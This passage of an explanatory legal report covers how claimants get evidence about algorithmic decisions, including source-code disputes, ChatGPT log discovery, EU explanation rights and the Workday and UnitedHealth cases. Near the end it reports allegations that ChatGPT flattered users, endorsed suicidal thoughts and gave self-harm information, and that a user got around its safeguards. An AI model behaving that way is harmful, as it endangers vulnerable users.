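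An appeals court in New Jersey reached the opposite conclusion in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It ordered Cybergenetics to release the code under a protective order, which limits who can see evidence and what they can do with it. The court pointed out that code could carry out a sound method incorrectly. Its example was FST, a similar program whose code another court had ordered released. Independent reviewers found that FST left out some of the DNA data. This step was missing from its documentation and could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty.

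The New Jersey court also gave less weight to the existing studies. Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed papers, and Cybergenetics or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies. All of them tested versions of TrueAllele older than the one used on Pickett's sample. Earlier courts that accepted the program had relied on the same evidence.

Cybergenetics had offered to let the defence inspect the code, but only at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, with handwritten notes and no electronic devices. The expert would have been automatically liable for $1 million for a breach and would have needed $3 million of insurance. The court found that these conditions would make a meaningful review impossible.

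*Chubbs* is much closer to the usual outcome. Cen and colleagues identified 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over TrueAllele's source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. Courts mostly refused under both legal tests, the one based on whether scientists generally accept the method and the one that requires judges to consider its testing and error rates themselves. The three exceptions are among the more recent cases, and in each the defence could point to errors that reviewers had found in the code of comparable software. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that one disclosure can make the next easier to obtain.

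Most of the courts that issued the 21 refusals relied on TrueAllele without letting the defence's experts check its code. The refusals do not show that the program is unreliable. Validation studies can show that a program is usually right, but a defendant has one result from one sample and no known correct answer to compare it with.

### A warning instead of disclosure

The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar approach in a case about COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica investigated. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its reoffending scales, and the judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores without knowing how the program weighted its inputs and which people it had compared him with.

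In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the court held that Loomis had received due process under the US Constitution. It reasoned that he could check his criminal history and questionnaire answers for mistakes and dispute the resulting scores. The court also relied on studies from other states, including New York, although nobody had completed one on Wisconsin's population. It required future reports with a COMPAS score to warn judges that the formula was secret and that no Wisconsin study had been completed, but it did not order the company to disclose the formula.

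A warning may make a judge more cautious, but it doesn't help a defendant find an error. Loomis could have discovered that the program had counted a conviction twice, but not that it gave too much weight to a correctly recorded one. For that, he would have needed the formula, or the ability to vary one input at a time and see how the score changed.

### "A person made the decision"

In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the applicants wanted to know how software had affected Canada's refusal to let one of them study there. Immigration officers used Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that condenses each application into a spreadsheet row and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. It can also display a risk indicator from a separate program. The applicants argued that this presentation limited the officer's independent judgement, and asked for the spreadsheets, the officer's working notes and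 the risk score.

The government replied that Chinook only organised information and that the officer made the decision. The court agreed. It found the notes "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all". It found the risk score irrelevant because the program had not assigned one to these applicants. It considered the spreadsheets unnecessary because their information was also in the main case system. The immigration department had already deleted the spreadsheets, which it did daily. The judge remarked that daily deletion might not be best practice but did not order the department to stop.

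The main system's records could show what the applicants had submitted, but not what the officer saw on the screen, what was left out, or the order in which it appeared. The court accepted the government's description of the tool without examining the tool itself. The officer may well have read the whole file, but the deleted spreadsheet was one of the few records that could have helped to test this.

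The American insurer State Farm has made a similar argument in *Huskey v. State Farm*, in which two Black homeowners allege that its software subjects claims from Black customers to more scrutiny. They want to sue on behalf of many customers, so they must show that a common practice affected all of them. State Farm says its employees decide each claim individually.

The court first limited discovery to identifying the tools. State Farm produced about 14,700 pages and confirmed that it used nearly two dozen tools, but the plaintiffs got no data on individual claims and no answer on whether anyone had tested the tools for racial bias. State Farm then wanted the court to decide on this evidence whether the case could proceed as a class action. In June 2025 the court refused and ordered the next phase of discovery. The plaintiffs want the tools' inputs and outputs for each claim, which would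 show how closely employees' decisions followed the software.

In GIJN's tips for journalists, Hilke Schellmann suggests asking an agency why it would spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on a tool that ranks people and then ignore the rankings.

### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Courts can protect a trade secret without letting secrecy determine the outcome of a case. A school district in Houston used secret software called EVAAS to rate teachers by their pupils' test results and to help decide whom to dismiss. The teachers' union sued, and its expert got access to some of the code under a protective order but could not reproduce the scores. Each score depended on those of all the other teachers, so even a complete copy of one teacher's file would not have been enough to reproduce that teacher's score.

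In 2017 the judge let the vendor keep its secrets but allowed the teachers' due process claim to go ahead, reasoning that the proper remedy for secret scores was to overturn the policy that relied on them. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify. Ruth could use this argument only if a public body had rejected her, because the constitutional right to due process doesn't bind private employers.

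In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), people with developmental disabilities in Idaho challenged a program that had cut their care budgets. The court had the state disclose the program's training data, formula and individual results. The claimants also asked for records of tests for accuracy and bias, and learned that the state had never carried out any. Without disclosure, they could not have known whether the state had failed to test the program or was withholding the results.

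Objections about privacy and cost failed in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a case about Michigan's system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud. The state's unemployment agency said confidentiality laws protected a list of about 44,000 affected people, and estimated that checking contractors' emails for legally privileged material would cost $1.5 million. It also proposed to produce records by opening them one screen at a time, printing each page and scanning the printouts. Opposing lawyers said a single database query could export the same data. The court ordered production and held that the agency could not use its superior knowledge of its own data to obstruct discovery.

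The same kind of argument has succeeded in other cases. A group of authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books. The court refused their request for some of the raw training data, partly because Meta's technical paper described that data as "massive" compared with the data Meta had actually used. The authors learned of an internal database of the company's data-source approvals only because a document Meta handed over contained a link to it. Meta had not searched that database before the court ruled in its favour on fair use, an exception to copyright, in June 2025. The court ordered further discovery that November.

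Sometimes nobody will admit to holding the records. Workday says that applicants' data belong to the employers that use its software, and those employers have sent Mobley's lawyers back to Workday.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

A copyright case has produced the most detailed public record of a dispute over AI logs. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI had copied Times articles to train the models behind ChatGPT and that ChatGPT reproduced the articles for users. Other publishers brought similar claims, which the court combined. OpenAI holds both the training data and the logs of ChatGPT's conversations.

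OpenAI first let the publishers search the training data in a "sandbox", a tightly controlled computer system that they could use only in a room in San Francisco. On 14 November 2024, after the publishers had spent more than 150 hours on searches, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure or file names, and the publishers said they could no longer rely on it to trace their articles. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* attributes the loss to a settings change that the Times had requested, and describes the drive that held the searches as temporary and not meant for storage. By both accounts, the training data was intact, so the publishers could repeat the searches, though this would take more time and money.

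Deleted conversations are a more serious problem because nobody can recreate them. The publishers suing OpenAI learned in November 2024 that it had not preserved all of its output logs since they sued. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered chats that users had deleted. Wang refused within days to reconsider or narrow it, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

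OpenAI objected that the order violated the privacy of people not involved in the lawsuit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that conversations with AI should have legal protection, a kind of "AI privilege". District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. The two sides later agreed that OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs would end on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and go on preserving logs linked to web domains that the publishers identified.

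OpenAI and the publishers also fought over how many logs the publishers could see. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search this sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the full sample, finding the anonymised records relevant and protected by several privacy safeguards. Stein upheld her order in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

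The complete sample matters because calculating how often ChatGPT copies articles requires counting the conversations without copying too. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation out of 100,000, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 examples, enough to estimate the rate. But the sample has to be representative. If people who use ChatGPT to get round a paywall are more likely to delete their chats, the surviving logs will understate how common copying was.

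OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with about 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang called the data "unusable", and the company supplied a less redacted version the following month. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Later logs could not show how often ChatGPT had copied articles without the filter.

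O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* that the dispute escalated in July. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI spent two years telling the court that it could not readily search its data for their articles, although it had already run such searches. They say they discovered this when they questioned an OpenAI witness a second time in April 2026. They also allege that the company kept deleting logs after the preservation order and had to replace more than a million of the 20 million conversations as a result. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error.

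The News Plaintiffs want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, and to treat it as established that the logs contain, or would have contained, substantial copying. Their motion gives only their side, and many of its key passages are blacked out. OpenAI says it complied with the order to produce the sample. It accuses the Times of deleting evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models. It also says the plaintiffs withdrew a study in October after OpenAI pointed out that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this.

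On 2 November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which can decide all or part of a case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Nearly three years of litigation had established that a court can order an AI company to hand over millions of users' conversations. The publishers had enough money to keep fighting for those conversations, but few people in Ruth's position would.

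### A three-part test for judges

Cen and colleagues propose a test to make such disputes more predictable. A judge would first compare what each side has, using the paper's list of seven resources, which range from models and data to expertise. The request fails if the claimant can already prove the claim without more access, or could not prove it even with everything the company has. Ruth's request would pass, because she has no score to examine and the hospital's records could show whether her age affected it.

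The judge would then work out the least access needed to reproduce the basic facts of the claim, such as the query access, settings and sample of applications that the researchers suggest for hiring cases. Ruth's actual request succeeds if

requested benefit / requested risk ≥ minimum benefit / minimum risk

where the benefit is to the claimant and the risk is to the company. Suppose the minimum access has a benefit of 60 and a risk of 20, a ratio of 3. If Ruth also asked for the source code, the benefit might rise to 80 and the risk to 80. The ratio would fall to 1, and the judge would refuse the larger request.

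Finally, the company could offer a less risky substitute. In one of the researchers' examples, a rejected applicant wants to run paired applications through a screening system, but the employer says it has replaced the relevant version. The employer could instead offer to have a neutral expert analyse past applicants' data. The judge would accept this only if it were equally useful for proving the applicant's claim and had at least as high a ratio of benefit to risk. If the company refused all access, the judge or jury could be allowed to assume that the evidence would have counted against it.

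The substitute might be good enough for one of Ruth's claims but not for another. Past data could show that the software advanced fewer older applicants, even among applicants with similar qualifications, but not what would have happened to her own application with a different date of birth, unless someone could still run the old version.

The second step is less precise than it looks, because judges would have to put numbers on benefits and risks that nobody can measure well. Cen and colleagues define the benefit as roughly what the claimant would have to spend to recreate the access. By that definition, access to a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train has a very large benefit, even if it would add little to the evidence. Yet they expect requests for a model's full internal values to fail. Judges may find it easier to use the test as a list of questions than as a calculation.

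### Do people win when they get access?

Stewart examined 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, looking for a link between access to evidence and success. Most of the disputes were American, and they included regulators' cases as well as lawsuits.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate among resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
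| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challenges succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases with some access, compared with 1 of the 11 without any. That one success was in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry. According to Stewart, all six challenges that failed with full access were claims against online platforms that had legal immunity for content posted by users.

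These figures don't show that if more people had access, 93% of them would win, and Stewart doesn't claim they do. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, and people who get the records and find nothing wrong may drop their complaints. Judges may also be readier to order disclosure in cases that already look strong. Government agencies can demand records and choose which cases to bring, so their successes are weak evidence of how an individual with the same documents would fare.

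The coding also makes the link between access to records and success look stronger. In borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and as having none if they could say only that it was biased. This rule sorts some cases by how strong they already were, so it would produce a link even if access made no difference.

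Stewart coded every case alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and made the same choice about access in 47. That shows consistency, not accuracy. Several codes conflict with other accounts of the same cases:

- *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* counts as a success with full access, although the parties settled before they exchanged evidence about the rejected applicants.
- The Apple Card investigation counts as a success because the bank changed a policy, although the regulator found no unlawful discrimination.
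- *People v. Wakefield* counts as a success with full access to DNA software. Cen and colleagues report that the court in that case allowed the use of TrueAllele without disclosure of its source code.
- *Gonzalez v. Google* counts as a failure with full access, although Cen and colleagues cite a commentator who found that the only factual evidence of how the recommendations worked was one screenshot.

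The totals don't quite match the list of cases either. Stewart's appendix contains 14 resolved cases without access, not 11, and 13 of them failed. Three of those 13 failed because the claimants had to go to private arbitration, so the lack of evidence may not have affected the result. The study also includes only two of the TrueAllele disputes, both as successes, and leaves out the many refusals.

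A recount from the appendix shows that 94 of 101 resolved cases with access succeeded, compared with 1 of 14 without, so the basic contrast holds despite these discrepancies. People who win these cases usually have some evidence of how the system behaved. To find out whether disclosure itself changes the outcome, researchers would need to compare similar claims with and without access.

### Rights to an explanation in Europe

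Under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, a person subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" before suing. The person doesn't have to show that anything went wrong, which at this stage avoids the circular problem of needing a company's information to justify asking for it.

The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder for companies to evade this right by saying that somebody else made the final choice. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

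In February 2025 the court ruled on how much a company must explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

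The court also ruled that national law can't automatically exclude trade secrets from the right of access. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's.

If Ruth had applied to a hospital in Munich that relied heavily on the score, she could therefore have asked how the software had used her data. The answer might have revealed that the software had overlooked her nineteen years of payroll work, but it would not have given her the data on other applicants that she would need to show age bias. She would also have had to trust the company's explanation unless an authority or court checked it. Among the cases that Stewart studied, four people received detailed explanations but no access to evidence, and all four failed. Four is a very small number, but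 the result is consistent with the idea that an explanation is less useful to people who cannot test it.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer of most kinds of high-risk system, including hiring software. The right applies when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right could help when a recruiter makes the final choice. But it doesn't entitle people to test the system or see its logs. The article is in the same chapter as the duty to report serious incidents, so the postponement of the high-risk rules makes its practical starting date similarly unclear.

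### When a refusal counts against the company

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets courts order defendants to disclose relevant evidence to people who say a defective product injured them. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must first present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can take steps to protect trade secrets.

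Normally the claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

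For very complex products, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would still find it excessively difficult to prove after disclosure. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

Suppose a medical AI system recommends a dangerous dose and a patient is injured. The hospital's record of the recommendation might make the patient's claim plausible. If the developer then refused to hand over its test results, the court would presume a defect, and the developer would have to show that the system was sound. The directive reduces the circular problem but doesn't remove it, because the patient would still need some initial evidence.

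Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so its disclosure rules had not been tested as of 5 December. Claims about older products fall under the 1985 directive, which has no disclosure duty. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there generally won't be able to rely on the directive itself against a private company.

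The directive would not help Ruth. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and lost or corrupted data, but not discrimination or lost wages alone. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, whose disclosure rules might have helped in some discrimination claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The Rotterdam welfare model

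If a public agency uses the system, people may be able to get records without suing or having suffered any harm. Most public-records laws don't cover private companies directly, so the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) advises reporters to look for vendors that work with public agencies. Garance Burke of the Associated Press says that records requests have sometimes produced the list of variables in a model and, in some cases, the weight of each. Emails can show what officials expected a tool to do. Burke's team also found an audit of a child welfare tool in Colorado suggesting that the tool's mere existence made social workers about 30% more likely to rate families as high risk.

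The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud and help choose whom to investigate. It suspended the model in 2021 after criticism from its own audit office. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, sought details through freedom of information requests and obtained the model itself and its training data, which covered 12,707 people the city had previously investigated. The newsroom published its findings with *WIRED* in 2023.

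The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, family situation, command of Dutch and caseworkers' subjective judgements. With a working copy, the reporters could test as many profiles as they liked. They changed one characteristic at a time to see how it affected the score, and used the training data to compare the scores of different groups.

The reporters found that being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch could all raise a person's score. The model did not use ethnicity directly, but language could act as a substitute for it. The model was also not much better than random selection at finding fraud. The reporters could separate the model's behaviour from the caseworkers' decisions, which the claimants in *Mehrara* and *Huskey* could not do.

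Even with this access, the training data could not show how much fraud there was among people nobody had investigated, because they recorded what earlier investigations had found. A high score also doesn't prove that the city investigated a particular person because of it, or that the investigation was unjustified. To establish either, the person would need their own score and case file.

If Ruth's hospital group were public, a request might get her the software contract, the cut-off and emails about why the managers chose it. If it were private, she would probably have to sue to get them.

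## Showing that the system caused the harm

Suppose Ruth sues and a judge orders the hospital to hand over its records, which confirm that the screening software gave her a score of 31 against a cut-off of 50. To connect that score to the job she didn't get, she must still show that the hospital used the software on her application, that its output played a part in the decision, that a different output would have changed the result, and that the rejection harmed her. The hospital can win by defeating any one of these claims.

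The log proves that the software scored her. Showing that the score mattered is harder if the hospital says that recruiters review every application and often overrule the software. Investigators can check that claim against the hiring records. Applicants who score 49 and 50 are nearly identical by the software's measure, so recruiters who judge for themselves should treat them much the same. If recruiters interviewed 2 of the 90 people who scored from 47 to 49, but 24 of the 80 who scored from 50 to 52, the cut-off largely determined who got an interview. If they interviewed 25 of the 90, the rates would be 28% and 30%, and the cut-off probably had little influence.

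The but-for test doesn't require the software to be the only cause. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court gave the example of a crash that happens because one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn. Each mistake is a but-for cause, since the crash would not have happened without it. The test works badly when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If Ruth had also ticked "no" beside a licence question, and a separate rule rejected everyone who did so, neither the score nor the tick box would pass the test. Some courts then ask whether each was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

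A better score would have got Ruth an interview, but not necessarily the job. If the hospital interviewed ten people for the post, she may have lost only a one-in-ten chance of the salary. American courts sometimes compensate people for a lost chance. In *Dougherty v. Barry* (1989), a federal appeals court held that a group of firefighters who had lost a fair chance at two promotions should share the value of those promotions.

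### Replaying the decision

Counterfactual replay, which means running a decision again with one thing changed, is the most direct way to find out whether a different output would have changed the result. An expert loads the version of the software that scored Ruth, with the same settings and job advertisement, and submits her original application. If the score is again 31, the reconstruction is probably faithful. The expert then corrects her payroll experience from zero to nineteen years and changes nothing else. A new score of 68 would show that the misread résumé put her below the cut-off, while a score of 38 would show that the misreading was an error but did not decide the outcome.

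A replay produces evidence about Ruth herself, unlike a test with invented CVs. To test whether the software failed, the expert corrects the record of her experience and runs it again. Changing her date of birth tests whether the software used her age, but an unchanged score doesn't rule that out, because the software may have inferred her age from the year she finished school.

If the software's answers vary from run to run, the expert has to run each version of the application many times. Suppose the software rejects the original application in 180 of 200 runs and the corrected one in 60 of 200. The misreading then raised Ruth's chance of rejection from 30% to 90%. That is strong evidence that the misreading caused her rejection, although she might have been rejected even without it.

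All of this depends on what the vendor and the hospital kept.

| Missing record | What a replay can no longer show |
|---|---|
| Model version | How the software that scored Ruth would have responded to the change |
| Prompt (the written instructions given to a language model) | Whether the model or the vendor's instructions produced the low score |
| Cut-off and other settings | Whether the new score would have been high enough |
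| Text extracted from the résumé | Whether the software misread it on the day |
| Other applications | Where Ruth would have come, if the software ranks applicants against each other |

Cen and colleagues note that a developer may update or retire a model before anyone can examine it. Running Ruth's application through the current version is a poor substitute for testing the original, because the vendor may have fixed a fault or introduced one since April.

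### How many rejections did the software cause?

Without a replay, Ruth may have only statistics about groups. Suppose the hospital rejected 70% of applicants at the screening stage before it introduced the software and 84% afterwards. Out of every 1,000 applicants, it now rejects 840, of whom it would have rejected 700 anyway. The excess share is the proportion of rejections that the software added:

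excess share = (84 − 70) / 84 = 14 / 84 ≈ 17%

The software had a large effect, cutting the share of applicants who got through from 30% to 16%. But for a rejected applicant chosen at random, the chance that the software caused the rejection is only about one in six, and a civil court normally requires more than one in two.

The excess share exceeds one half only if the rejection rate more than doubles, and a rate of 70% cannot double. American judges have faced this problem in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied the doubling threshold to claims that the anti-nausea drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, because the families relied on statistics to show what had caused each child's injury.

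The 17% assumes, among other things, that the hospital would have gone on rejecting 70% without the software. If more people were applying for the same number of jobs, the rate would have risen anyway. Suppose rejections rose from 70% to 80% over the same period in departments that never used the software. Then only 4 of the 14 points could be attributed to the software, and the excess share would fall to about 5%.

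The calculation also assumes that the software never let through anyone whom recruiters would have rejected. If it did, it must have caused more than 14 rejections per 100 applicants to produce the same net increase. At the extreme, recruiters would have rejected all 16 applicants who got through, and the software rejected all 30 whom recruiters would have chosen. The software would then have caused 30 of the 84 rejections, or 36%, which is still less than half.

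Finally, the 17% is an average and may not apply to Ruth. In her replay, the misreading raised the chance of rejection from 30% to 90%. The same formula gives 60/90, or 67%, so she was more likely than not denied the interview because of the misreading. Group figures can show that a practice caused harm, but a claimant seeking compensation usually needs evidence closer to her own case.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

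Derek Mobley's lawsuit depends on the difference between harm to a group and harm to one person. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. According to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*, he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

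The plaintiffs cite testimony from a Workday witness that employers received more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If Mobley had that chance each time, 100 failures in a row would happen about once in 2,700 times. For someone with a 1% chance at each job, it would happen more than a third of the time. A long run of rejections is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the software, the employers or the competition was responsible.

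Mobley asked to notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join his age claim. Workday objected that it doesn't recommend candidates, so nobody could have been denied a recommendation. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) rejected this argument, partly because of Workday's own description of its Candidate Skills Match feature. The feature uses AI to compare an applicant's skills with the job advertisement and shows the employer whether the match is "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Rita Lin wrote that a "low" result could count as a denied recommendation.

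Under Lin's order, applicants belong to the group only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and did not recommend hiring them. The employer must also have received the result, unless Workday's software rejected the applicant automatically. She left the parties to agree on which scores amount to a recommendation.

Under her definition, the system must have been used and its output must have reached the employer, but nobody has to prove that an applicant would otherwise have got the job. She explained that applicants who want a court to stop a practice need only show that it denied them the chance to compete on an equal footing and that they intend to apply again. In the hospital example, all 1,000 applicants would have faced the software, including the 700 whom the hospital would have rejected anyway. Lin noted that an applicant's qualifications could still affect a claim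 for damages, and suggested that the court could handle those claims individually after deciding whether the software discriminates.

That decision requires evidence that the software disadvantages older applicants, and the plaintiffs have struggled to get it. In January 2026 they asked for six more months, saying that Workday had produced documents late or incompletely and that they were still waiting for its bias audits, according to the court's order of 14 January. The judge thought the plaintiffs' lawyers were partly responsible for the delay and said the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360.

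In May a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, ruled that the plaintiffs could not have Workday's bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. A year earlier, Lin had thought that Workday could probably get this data through a contract clause on court orders, at least to notify applicants. Beeler found that the clause gave Workday no legal right to obtain the data on demand. She did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

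On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, and that the software therefore learns to prefer similar people and reproduces old biases. They also cite the speed of some rejections, and argue that the software could have inferred Mobley's race from his résumé, which lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution.

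Workday denies that it trains its AI this way and says its tools assess qualifications. According to The American Bazaar, one of the claims Lin allowed to proceed in June similarly alleges that the software can pick up "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. In that ruling, she did not examine whether the software actually responds to such gaps.

Workday answered on 10 November with two filings, opposing the class action and asking Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday's first argument is that there is "no evidence" its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of those people. Three features are in dispute: Candidate Skills Match, a second tool that rates applications and a third that finds past applicants for new jobs. Two companies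 built them, and each employer decides whether to switch them on.

This objection concerns the first causal link, and evidence exists that could answer it. In 2025 Workday acknowledged that it can see which customers have enabled AI features. It also confirmed that it can look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match result if the customer consents. Checking 15,000 people against those records would be laborious, but far more informative than arguing about what can be inferred from their rejection emails.

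Workday's second argument is that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If this is accurate, it is the most serious weakness in the age claim. The plaintiffs must show a significant disparity between older and younger applicants and a causal link to a specific practice, and a judge considering whether to break up the group looks at evidence rather than at whether the allegations are plausible. The plaintiffs might estimate ages from graduation dates or work history, as Lin suggested for finding people to notify. The missing ages do not show that the software treats older people fairly, and Workday's criticism does not undermine whatever the expert found about race or sex.

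The third argument compares employers that used the disputed features with employers that did not. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' own declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is a rough version of the hospital's "before" and "after" figures, with the second group showing what happens without the AI. It weakens any claim that the software must have caused a long list of rejections, since many of the employers listed were apparently not using it.

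But the comparison can't show that the features have no effect. It comes from people who joined a lawsuit because employers had turned them down, and successful applicants had little reason to join. "Rejection or silence" is also the usual result of any job application. If a feature halved older applicants' interview rate from 10% to 5%, 90% would report rejection or silence without it and 95% with it, and personal declarations would hardly reveal the difference. A useful comparison would measure how often similar applicants reached an interview at each kind of employer, before and after the employer switched the feature on.

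Lin is due to hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members will have to pursue their claims individually, and each will need the kind of evidence that Ruth needs.

### What a "90% error rate" counts

The best-known number in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* is the 90% error rate that the families' complaint attributes to nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. This number also needs a closer look because it is based on appeals. The complaint alleges that when patients challenged a denial, the insurer or an administrative judge reversed it more than nine times in ten, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

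On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. Nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800, so the true share of wrong denials could be from under 1% to nearly 100%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, in which case the 90% reversal rate would overstate the share of all denials that were wrong. But some very ill patients with strong cases may not have the energy to appeal.

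Even a correct reversal rate would not measure the program's accuracy. An appeal may succeed because a doctor sends new records, and a reviewer may have refused the claim for a reason unrelated to the prediction. To measure the program's error rate, an analyst would take a random sample of patients, including those whose care UnitedHealth approved, and compare the days of care the program predicted with the days independent clinicians thought each patient needed.

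UnitedHealth's defence that human reviewers made the coverage decisions disputes a different link, the one between the software's output and those decisions. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but he let two contract claims continue. The insurance documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would decide on coverage, so the families could argue that UnitedHealth broke this promise if it left the decisions to software. Tunheim did not rule on whether it had, and whether human reviewers made the decisions became a central question in the remaining claims.

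Internal records could help to show whether reviewers made their own decisions. The complaint alleges that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's prediction. If so, a human signature would be weak evidence of independent judgement. Close agreement alone doesn't show that reviewers deferred to the program, since they might agree with it because it is usually right. A better test would be to give the same files to reviewers who can't see the prediction and compare their decisions with the original ones.

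The families must then prove that the denials harmed them. Gene Lokken's family says it paid for about a year of his care, which it could prove with bills. To show that a denial worsened a patient's health or hastened a death, the families would need medical evidence of what the denied care would have achieved.

### Chat transcripts after a suicide

Families suing over chatbots and suicide often have the system's exact words. A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. In *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?*, Austin (2026) recounts the allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. The plaintiffs say OpenAI gave the chatbot a "sycophantic design", meant to please and validate its users, and released it without enough safety testing.

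A complete transcript can prove that a person used a chatbot and read its replies. It can also show whether the chatbot urged the person to seek help, and whether it did so before or after a harmful reply. Excerpts are less reliable because each side can choose which parts to present.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They say in their complaint that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him. OpenAI replied in November, denying that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. It also said that he had been having suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards.

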